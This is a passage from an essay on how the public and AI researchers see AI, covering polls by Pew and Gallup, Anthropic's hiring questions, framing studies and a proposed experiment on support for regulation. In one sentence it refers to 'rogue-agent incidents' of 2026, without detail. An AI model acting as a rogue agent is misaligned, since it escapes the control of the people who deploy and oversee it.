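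Anthropic's managers seem to worry about this too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company asks applicants about putting its mission ahead of the future share price, and that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Applicants' answers can't reveal much, because anyone can guess the right one. What employees do after Anthropic's stock market listing may reveal more. Once they can sell their shares, many will be rich enough to leave, and those who stay will presumably have some reason besides money. That reason might be the mission or fascination with the work.

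### The public and the promise

The public is much less hopeful about AI than the experts, as the Pew survey that Pethokoukis cited showed. Pew asked again in June 2025 and found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In the same poll, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high. These polls predate the rogue-agent incidents and mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, either of which could have changed people's minds.

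Experts and the public disagree more about the benefits of AI than about its dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers came from 92 countries, though those in Britain answered much like the rest.

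*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviewed earlier polls and found that majorities also wanted AI regulated. Gallup reported in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Gallup's question raised the possibility of delay but did not mention that people could die waiting for a cure, which Bostrom and Andreessen would say is the harm that matters. A fair poll would describe both the possible cures and the possible disasters, and ask how many years people were willing to wait.

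It is also uncertain whether hopeful or frightening accounts of AI change which laws people support. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants who read their headlines to rate dangers, not to choose between laws. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) compared people who saw AI mainly as a risk with people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Views on regulation were more closely tied to political ideology among those who saw risk, while those who saw opportunity judged policies more by their content. But participants already held these views of AI, so whatever led them to those views may also explain the differences.

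A proper test would give one group an essay like Altman's or Amodei's, another a warning, and a third something unrelated, then ask everyone whether they support a specific bill. If 70% of people would support the bill anyway and the hopeful essay lowered that to 67%, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Even then, the study would measure only the effect of one essay on ordinary readers. The people who decide on AI laws hear the promise of abundance many times, often from the executives in person.
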